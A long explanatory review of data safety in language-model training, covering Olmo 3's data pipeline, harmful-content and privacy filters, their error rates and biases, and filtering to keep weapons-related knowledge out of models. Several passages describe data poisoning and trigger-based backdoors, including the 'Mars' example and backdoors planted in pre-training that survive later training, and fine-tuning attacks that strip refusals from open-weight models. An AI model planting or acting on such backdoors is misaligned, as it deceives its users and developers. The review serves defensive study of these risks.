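# Data safety in large language model training, from pre-training to alignment

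## Training stages, data risks and the taxonomies that sort them

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text which piece of text tends to come next, and it writes by producing one piece at a time. Developers train the model in stages. The first and largest stage uses text gathered mostly from the web. Later stages use much smaller collections of worked examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Data safety means preventing harmful content, private information and deliberately planted text in these collections from damaging the finished model or the people it affects. The better-known safeguards on chatbots act on users' messages and the model's replies rather than on the training data.

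Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so a concrete account has to come from one of the few that publish it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The larger model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, so a data problem found at the end is expensive to fix. Far stronger models now exist, but outsiders can follow this one's training from the web pages used in pre-training to the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

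### One model, stage by stage

Pre-training is the first stage. The Olmo 3 pre-training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages make up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%, and the rest is mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled sites, so they can be the work of almost anyone who has put up a website. Nobody reads the whole mix, since one person spending a minute on each document, without sleeping, would need more than 7,000 years.

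Fairly crude software screens the text instead. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and applied rules about web address, length, symbols, repetition and language, which cut the pool by 84.6%. Removing exact and near copies, known as deduplication, then reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Most of this filtering is meant to improve quality and reduce costs. Among the steps they describe for web text, the one aimed most directly at harmful content is a blocklist of spam and adult sites. An extra check for personal information removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

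Mid-training is a short, late phase of pre-training on better or more specialised text. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens, about 58% of them from sources that the developers label synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote the text. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and the open-weight model Qwen3 rewrote mathematics pages. About 14% of the whole mix, all of it from the synthetic sources, is instructions and step-by-step reasoning more typical of later stages, which the developers included to prepare the model for those stages. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents.

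Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. The 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, learned from 2.25 million such examples, just under 4% of which concern safety. Many of the prompts come from public collections, including 76,209 from WildChat, a log of real conversations between the public and a chatbot. Models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers. The team had to filter out answers that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

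The next stage is preference training, which uses 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce the first kind of answer than the second. In an older and still common method, people choose between the answers. Here, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large one would usually do better. The final stage is reinforcement training on 104,869 prompts. The model writes its own answers, and a program scores those that can be checked, such as sums or code, while another model scores the rest.

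The last stage of training uses far less data than the first. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 23.7 terabytes of text for pre-training, 600 gigabytes for mid-training and the long-document phase combined, and 180 gigabytes, under 1% of the pre-training volume, for everything afterwards. The relative size of the middle phases varies between models. They used about a fortieth as much data as pre-training in Olmo 3, but two fifths as much in SmolLM3, another open model in the same comparison, which used 8 trillion tokens for pre-training and 3.2 trillion for its middle phases.

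Anyone can download the data for every training stage of Olmo 3 and a handful of other models, such as the Swiss model Apertus. Ai2 has continued its open releases, and its *Introducing Olmicro*, posted on 30 November 2026, announced five small, fully open base models. Developers of "open-weight" models like Qwen 3 publish the trained parameters without the data, and for closed commercial systems outsiders have only the developer's own reports. Regulation has done little to change this. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) mapped the EU AI Act, the American NIST risk framework and an ISO management standard onto the steps of building a model. The duties to document and report cluster near deployment, but developers choose their data at the start of the process, where regulators have the least visibility.

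### Three risks and four kinds of technique

Harmful content is text that teaches a model to produce something damaging. For example, a model trained on many forum threads full of racist abuse can continue an insult with more abuse, even though the people who wrote the threads never meant to influence a model.

A model can memorise a passage containing private information closely enough to reproduce it for a stranger. To decide which documents to exclude, Ettinger and colleagues ask whether a document of that type is meant for the public. This is a better test than whether the document contains a name, because a conference paper and a bank statement may contain the same name and employer. The paper can stay because researchers write papers for publication, but the bank statement should be excluded.

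Poisoned data is material that someone places in a training set to make the model behave as they want. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who adds the word "Mars" to some training examples and pairs it with harmful output. The trained model behaves normally until a user's question contains "Mars". The word is the trigger, and the planted behaviour it sets off is a backdoor.

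Poisoning does not need a trigger. Someone who fills a dataset with praise for a product, for example, wants to influence every answer about that product. Definitions in the literature are inconsistent on this point. Chen and colleagues first define poisoning as any intentional manipulation of training data, then, in the next sentence, as adding data "with triggers". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the simplest form of the attack as adding a trigger and changing the label. The broad definition is safer, because a defender who looks only for triggers will miss attacks that don't use them.

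A reader could, with effort, recognise harmful or private content in a document, but whether the document counts as poison depends on why it is there. The same page of abuse could be ordinary web text or part of an attack, and its wording alone may not show which.

Against these risks developers do four kinds of thing:

- **Filter:** drop a document, example or token before training.
- **Clean:** keep the item but change or blank out part of it.
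- **Protect:** leave the data in and change how the model learns from it, for instance by limiting the influence of any one record or by adding labels and counter-examples.
- **Monitor:** record where data came from, and test the data and the model for signs of trouble.

Real projects combine these methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a text pipeline that removes personal information, filters toxic content in many languages and applies website owners' opt-outs retroactively, so a new opt-out also removes older copies of the page. The first version, *Apertus* (2025), used Goldfish loss, a training loss that skips some tokens to make verbatim recall harder. At the fine-tuning stage, *DataShield* (2026) uses two of the four methods, dropping the riskiest examples and masking unsafe segments in others. For monitoring, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of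 Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists safety tests repeated after each round of alignment and canary tests, in which developers plant unique harmless strings in the training data and later check whether the model can recite them.

| Stage | Filter | Clean | Protect | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Site blocklists, toxicity filters, owners' opt-outs | Stripping personal details and repeated passages | Deduplication, Goldfish loss, differential privacy | Provenance records, canary tests |
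| Mid-training | Dropping text that matches test questions | Rewriting web text with a model | As in pre-training | Trial runs on each data source |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dropping high-risk examples | Masking unsafe segments | Adding safety examples | Dataset audits, repeated safety tests |
| Preference and reinforcement training | Dropping prompts or answers by topic | Correcting wrong labels | Scoring by program where answers are checkable | Checks on the reward model |

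Deduplication is a form of filtering because it removes copies, but its safety use is protective, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The table's mid-training row contains little about safety. Olmo 3's trial runs measured whether a source improved mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and its removal of test questions prevents inflated benchmark scores but doesn't make the model safer. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model, could in principle go in any row.

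### Four ways to divide the subject

Surveys of the field draw the boundaries between problems differently. The broadest, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), draws on more than 900 papers and splits data safety into pre-training data, fine-tuning data, alignment data and data generation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the whole life of a system into eight stages, five of which cover what happens after training, such as packaging, prompting and tool use. Batzolis and colleagues use 32 stages, including six for data alone: sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, and provenance and integrity. Chen and colleagues, who screened 210 records and kept 94, instead group threats by mechanism, according to whether data is the target, vehicle, source or trigger.

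Two test cases show the differences. The first is the bank statement picked up by a web crawl. The second is a preference label that a dishonest annotator has flipped, so that the worse answer is marked as better.

| Scheme | Main divisions | The bank statement | The flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four for data | Pre-training data | Alignment data |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Eight stages | Data collection, then again pre-training | Post-training alignment |
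| Batzolis and colleagues | 32 stages, six for data | Sourcing or preprocessing | Annotation, then again alignment |
| Chen and colleagues | Eight threat types | Out of scope | Data poisoning |

The last scheme has no place for the bank statement because Chen and colleagues covered memorisation and leaks of personal information in their earlier survey. That division is reasonable, but a reader who assumes that "data security" covers all three main risks would miss one of them.

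A flipped label fits two categories in the finest scheme, even though that scheme is built on sharp boundaries. Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage wherever there is a change in who could attack, what they could tamper with or how they would gain access to it. For example, they separate supervised fine-tuning from alignment because the people who curate instruction data can poison the first by planting instructions, while those who rank answers or train the reward model (the model that learns to score answers from people's rankings) can poison the second by corrupting labels. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put both in a single stage and so lose this distinction. But a person who ranks answers is also an annotator, and Batzolis and colleagues list annotation separately in their data layer. They call their principle a guiding heuristic and derive the scheme from earlier literature, without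 measuring any attacks, so the overlap is less a mistake than a sign that the count of 32 should not be read as precise.

Other papers divide the stages differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) splits fine-tuning alone into three phases, while *A Lifecycle Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities* splits the whole lifecycle into training, inference and deployment. The systematic review of poisoning describes each attack by 34 traits rather than organizing them mainly by stage. The number of stages an author chooses reflects the author's purpose and isn't strong evidence about the models themselves.

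### Where the categories strain

Wang and colleagues sort the filters used in pre-training into three groups. Heuristic filters apply fixed rules, such as lists of banned sites or words. Model-based filters use a trained classifier to judge each text. "Blackbox" filters are company policies and outside services whose criteria nobody has disclosed. Because this third group is defined by lack of disclosure rather than by method, some of its filters may be word lists or classifiers that belong in the first two groups.

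The mix-up affects their survey of 17 models and datasets. Eight entries carry the blackbox mark, and for three of them (DeepSeek-V2, ChatGLM and TigerBot) it is the only filtering on record. The mark establishes only that the developers said little, though a reader might take it for a distinct technique. The first group has the same problem, since Wang and colleagues note that most developers who use predefined rules do not reveal them. Ticks and dashes in their table show whether a technical report mentions a method, so the table is a decent guide to what companies disclose but a poor one to what they do. Separate columns for mechanism and disclosure would have been better.

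Wang and colleagues' treatment of poisoning has a more serious fault. In their chapter on data, they say that pre-training is increasingly recognised as vulnerable to poisoning, and cite work on lasting effects from very small amounts of it. In the next chapter, on pre-training itself, they write that this phase "typically does not involve active adversarial attacks" and discuss only filters against toxic and private text. The second statement may mean only that attacks are uncommon, not that they are impossible. Even so, it excludes poisoning from the discussion of filters, so they never consider whether those filters would catch a planted document.

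Recent work gives little support for the relaxed view. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can attack pre-training simply by publishing on the web, while attacks on later stages need access to some part of the developer's pipeline. The distinction is useful but slightly overstated, because outsiders have less access after pre-training but still have some. Members of the public contributed the WildChat prompts that went into Olmo 3's fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues list user feedback and open datasets among the routes an attacker can use.

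Sorting by stage is useful because it shows who could have tampered with the data and how thoroughly a developer can check it. Ettinger and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model look at the first page of each of roughly 156 million PDFs, but for the 9.7 billion web documents they used fastText, a far simpler and faster kind of classifier. A developer with two million fine-tuning examples can have a large model read every one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that "poisoning" names different problems, with different defences, depending on whether the attacker altered a web crawl, a set of instructions, a benchmark or a chatbot's stored memory.

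The stages in these schemes no longer match how developers train models. None of the four treats mid-training as a separate stage. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, Olmo 3's mid-training text would fall partly under pre-training, partly under fine-tuning (it includes an instruction dataset that Ai2 used to fine-tune an earlier model) and mostly under data generation, which is a source of data for every stage rather than a stage itself.

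Classifying a risk by where it enters training also does little to predict where the damage will appear. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that backdoors from pre-training can survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the way pre-training text describes AI systems affects how well aligned the finished model is, so even ordinary web pages could cause harm without an attacker. Batzolis and colleagues point out that harm can also pass from deployment back to training, because hostile feedback from users of one system can end up in the training data for the next.

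A single data source can enter several stages of training, as WildChat did with Olmo 3. Its conversations helped train the classifier that graded web pages for pre-training, and they are part of the instruction set in the mid-training mix. They also supplied 76,209 prompts for fine-tuning the larger Think model, 40,701 for preference training and 7,129 for reinforcement training. There is no evidence that anyone has abused this, but a team that checked WildChat only at the fine-tuning stage would have done so after it had already influenced pre-training and mid-training.

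## How filters for harmful text are built and tested

Developers usually filter for harmful text with a sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest, because running a strong model on billions of pages would cost too much. Pages that discuss harm without promoting it are hard to classify. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) gives the example of a medical article on preventing suicide, which a filter may discard because it contains the word "self-harm".

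### From web page to decision

The first test checks only the page's address. If the site is on a blocklist, software drops the page without analyzing its text. This takes almost no computation, and the medical article passes because its site isn't on the list. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), address filters can reduce pornography but do not deal with the other toxic text common on the web.

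Software then searches the text for banned words, which takes almost as little computation. The medical article fails here if "self-harm" is on the list, since word matching can't distinguish advice from encouragement. Which pages fail depends heavily on who wrote the list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two lists over pages from Common Crawl. The most common matches for the first, which the makers of the web corpus C4 used, were about sex and nudity. Those for the second, a hate-speech list called HateBase, included "slave" and "blacks" but also the innocent phrases "married to" and "of white".

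Word lists seem to work best against pornography. Mendu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up web corpora, C4 and FineWeb. Sexually harmful pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. Pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of each cleaned-up corpus. These figures don't isolate the effect of word lists, because both cleaned-up corpora also went through quality filters, which remove many shopping sites and so raise the share of everything else.

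Rules can make word matching less crude, for instance by flagging a page only if it contains at least two listed terms. A general health page that mentions self-harm once would then pass, though an article about suicide prevention might not. Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of the sentences in their sample but kept about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

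A small classifier trained on labelled examples can take some account of context when it scores how likely each page is to be harmful. Because this takes far more computation than a word search, some developers run the classifier only on pages that a word list has flagged. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using 0.83% as much computation as training. Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that sorts pages into safe, toxic and "topical". Topical pages, like the medical article, discuss a harm neutrally.

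If the score is doubtful, a developer can pass the page to a large general-purpose model with written guidelines. This is the most expensive step and often the most accurate, but its accuracy depends on the combination of model and prompt. With the prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o found 79% of toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and Gemma 2 27B found 23%. They had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model has to test the prompt again.

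The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the software drops a page. A lower threshold removes more harmful pages but also more harmless ones. There is no standard setting. For Perspective API, a Google service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, Mendu and colleagues used 0.4 and Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8, so a passage scoring 0.6 would count as toxic only under the first threshold.

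Precision and recall describe a filter's errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Mendu and colleagues measured them on web pages and on a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI.

| Filter | Web pages: precision | Web pages: recall | Short texts: precision | Short texts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
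| Perspective API | 80% | 51% | 82% | 55% |
| HarmFormer | 88% | 81% | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with prompt | 87% | 79% | 72% | 91% |

HarmFormer's scores for web pages overstate its accuracy because GPT-4o supplied the labels for that test. The scores therefore measure how often HarmFormer agrees with GPT-4o, whereas human experts labelled the web pages used for the other two rows. On the short texts, more than a third of what HarmFormer flagged was harmless. Its performance also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On web pages, it found 88% of the toxic sexual content but only 44% of the hateful or violent content, and most of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident.

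### Why filters discard so many harmless pages

Test sets like these contain a lot of harmful text. Toxic pages make up to a third of the 491 web pages that the experts labelled. They are much rarer in a real crawl, so a classifier that looks accurate in testing can be wrong about most of the pages it flags there.

Suppose that 0.1% of a collection of 100 million documents is harmful, which is 100,000 documents. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99.9 million harmless documents, it discards 999,000 of those. Its precision is

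95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 999,000) ≈ 9%.

The classifier removes more than ten harmless documents for each harmful one. To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless document in a thousand.

A second stage is often easier to build than a classifier that good. Suppose a slower model, also with 95% recall, rereads only the 1,094,000 flagged documents and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90,250 harmful documents and 49,950 harmless ones, raising precision from 9% to 64%. Because it reads only about 1% of the collection, it can cost about 90 times as much per document as the first classifier without costing more in total.

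Requiring both models to agree before dropping a document lowers recall from 95% to about 90%, because each added stage can let harmful text through. Similarly, when a word list is applied before a classifier, a page that contains none of the listed words never reaches the classifier. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent. In practice, the same pages tend to be hard for both. Mendu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and HarmFormer both had trouble with news reports of hateful incidents.

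Low precision can be acceptable. The 999,000 harmless documents are only 1% of the collection, and a developer who badly wants to keep some kind of knowledge out of a model may accept losing them. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Whether the loss is justified depends on which harmless documents are removed and how much of the targeted knowledge the filter actually keeps out of the model.

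### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Unlike Mendu and colleagues, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the text that their filters passed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they describe work at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pre-training data. They compared six ways of finding this information, including two versions of a prompted classifier.

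| Method | How it flags a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Density of names from a list of CBRN terms | Lowest |
| fastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules on what counts as harmful | High |
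| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the text | High |

The last method compares how well two models predict a document. One is an ordinary model, and the other has learned from harmful CBRN text or has examples of it in its prompt. If the second model predicts the document much better than the first, the document probably resembles the harmful material.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model trained to be helpful without refusing answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The team scored each classifier on how well it told the two sets of answers apart, using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and has a maximum of 1.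 They left out name matching, which covers only part of the harm.

The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pre-training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with name matching or with the prompted classifier.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The two datasets had the same number of examples because the team built the filtered set from a larger pool. At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would give 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code did not fall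 significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

This is decent evidence that a filter can remove some dangerous knowledge without doing obvious damage elsewhere, but the effect is small. The unfiltered model did little better than guessing, and the filtered one kept two thirds of that advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may come from ordinary biology that also helps with the questions, and some from documents that the classifier missed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The team also seems to have picked the threshold after seeing how models trained at several settings performed, which could slightly inflate the main result.

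The prompted classifier performed best on the synthetic documents, but adding it as a second step made the filter useless. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Name matching brought no consistent benefit either. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, though a model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples.

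Both explanations are plausible, and weaknesses in the test also make a gap of 0.02 weak grounds for preferring one classifier to another. The test documents were answers to exam questions, so each was either about weapons or about harmless science, while a real page can be long and mostly about something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also generated the harmless answers, and a variant of it generated the harmful ones, so the prompted classifier was classifying text from its own family of models.

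Filters are hard to check against real documents. The team read samples of what the filter flagged and found the kind of material they wanted to remove, but this checked only precision, not recall. In the worked example above, the first classifier misses 5,000 harmful documents among the nearly 99 million it passes, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 passed documents to find one mistake. Mendu and colleagues reduced this problem by first running a deliberately over-sensitive prompt on a million pages, which kept about 50,000 candidates. The experts then labelled a selection of these. The resulting estimate of recall still depends on the first prompt having missed little, which the team had checked on only about 200 pages found through search engines.

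A sensible order would be to rule out the worst classifiers with synthetic documents, compare the rest on labelled web pages, and make the final choice by training pairs of small models. The last step is expensive, but only that step exposed the bad filter here.

### Uneven errors

The pages that filters wrongly discard tend to cover particular subjects and mention particular people, so their loss is easier to notice than the loss of a random 1% of the web would be.

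Early audits of web corpora raised this concern. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the filtering of C4 was associated with fewer mentions of terms for groups that face discrimination. In 2024 Lucy and colleagues showed that even filters meant only to select a language carry cultural biases that can exclude some people's writing. Filters can also mistake ordinary usage in a minority dialect for abuse or poor English. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to deal with such problems. They single out Soldaini and colleagues, who built the Dolma corpus for Ai2's earlier models and tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

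The paper's own experiment measured how often filters remove mentions of different groups of people. It took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, and applied seven filters. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For women and men from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. A fastText toxicity classifier removed far less overall, but it still removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women, compared with 0.3% for Western men.

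Part of this gap arises because the filter removes pornography, as intended. Among the Western women in the removed text, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. But women appear less often in the remaining text, and a larger share of their appearances is removed along with the pornography. The method also counts only people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show how filtering affects text by or about everyone else.

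Origin had a less consistent effect than gender. C4's list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people, while HateBase removed a larger one. Toxicity classifiers also give different results on individual sentences. Profanity-check, a common classifier, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer who chooses a tool is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without realising it.

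Filters can wrongly remove text about health, news and identity because it shares vocabulary with abuse. Mendu and colleagues estimate that neutral discussion of harmful subjects makes up 3.4% of Common Crawl but 10.6% of FineWeb. The share is higher in FineWeb because quality filters favour news, health and law. Pages of this kind outnumber toxic ones in FineWeb by almost three to one, so a filter that confuses the two would wrongly remove a larger share of FineWeb than of the raw web. Even when a filter correctly removes toxic text, a model that has seen none may be worse at recognising it. Both studies cover only English, and a filter's errors in other languages could be different.

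### What developers disclose

Developers rarely publish enough to show whether their filters have these problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that documentation was fairly open for a period, but newer reports tended to describe filtering in generic terms.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are among the better documented cases. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The earlier *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that GPT-4o's filtering used OpenAI's Moderation API and "safety classifiers" to target child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN information. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets.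 Without figures for how much the filters removed or how often they were wrong, outsiders can't tell whether they worked.

Most of the 2026 documents give less detail. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the EU AI Act requires, is a little more specific. It lists measures that "may" be in use against illegal content: keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

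Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's measures as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". For the newer Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic (2026) mentions only "deduplication and classification" on its Transparency Hub. Neither mentions the CBRN classifier from the company's 2025 experiment, so they don't show whether Anthropic uses it in its products.

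Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that pornographic, violent and illegal material is removed "on a case-by-case basis", and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that card. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says only that the process "may" involve such filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

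The EU summaries have improved transparency less than they might have. On the standard form, developers give a general description of how they removed illegal content, but much of the text that safety filters target, such as technical biology or crude abuse, is legal. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 80 summaries and found many vague or incomplete. It found no summary for 46 other models.

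Google told *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, that it withholds details about its training data because they help attackers poison the data or extract private information. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company earned credit for explaining why it processes data but not for explaining how. The argument for secrecy has some force for a filter's word lists and thresholds, because someone who knew them could write text that passes. It is much weaker for the share of documents the filter removes and its error rates on different subjects, which would be of little use to an attacker.

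## Removing dangerous knowledge by filtering data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning how to do something dangerous, an attacker has no hidden skill to uncover. Stephen Casper, who co-led one of the main tests of this idea, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the model trained on filtered data "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

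Filtering can't guarantee that a model will never acquire dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn almost any subject from enough text. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore a capability after a safeguard has removed it. Researchers usually measure it in tokens or in training steps (one step is one update to the model). They often compare filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress something it already knows. Attackers can typically undo unlearning within a few hundred steps.

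### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The filtering was meant to remove the kind of biology knowledge tested by the WMDP questions, which overlaps with work on weapons but is fairly harmless in itself.

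Their two-stage filter, a word list followed by a classifier, used less than 1% as much computation as training. A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The main experiments relied mostly on the word list. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pre-training but added the classifier in mid-training, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

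The WMDP questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, nearly twice the score expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this harder test. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge or reading comprehension.

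The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removes. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also broke the post-training safeguards but gave the filtered models no knowledge of the target subject. Many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could disable such a safeguard by accident.

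O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure is only a rough guide to what an attacker would spend, because it includes the cost of writing the test questions.

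Filtering also fails when the prompt contains the dangerous knowledge. The team tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, so the two safeguards work better together. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

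The paper responds that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single abstract and a small model, but less reassuring for current agents, which can search through and combine many papers on their own.

The team also tried to make the filtered models' ignorance last longer by training them on false information. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added these to the mid-training data. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

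### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. For example, one web page in the training data for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the few relevant words.

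Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show real ability with weapons, and treated biology as the related subject to preserve. They tested two kinds of token filter. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. This keeps sentences intelligible, though the model may still learn some medicine from the context. In addition to masking the loss, removal replaces the tokens with a blank placeholder, which is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology knowledge.

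They express the effect as a compute slowdown. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computation C has loss L on medical text, and that an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with only C₀(L). Then

compute slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L).

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

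The 7,000 figure measures how little medical knowledge a model has on release, not how hard it is to add that knowledge later. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model to match the unfiltered one, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. The paper also acknowledges that loss overstates the effect of a filter that acts directly on it. The exam results are better evidence. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not lower scores in other subjects.

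Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective in tests with deliberately corrupted labels. A developer can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold to remove more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

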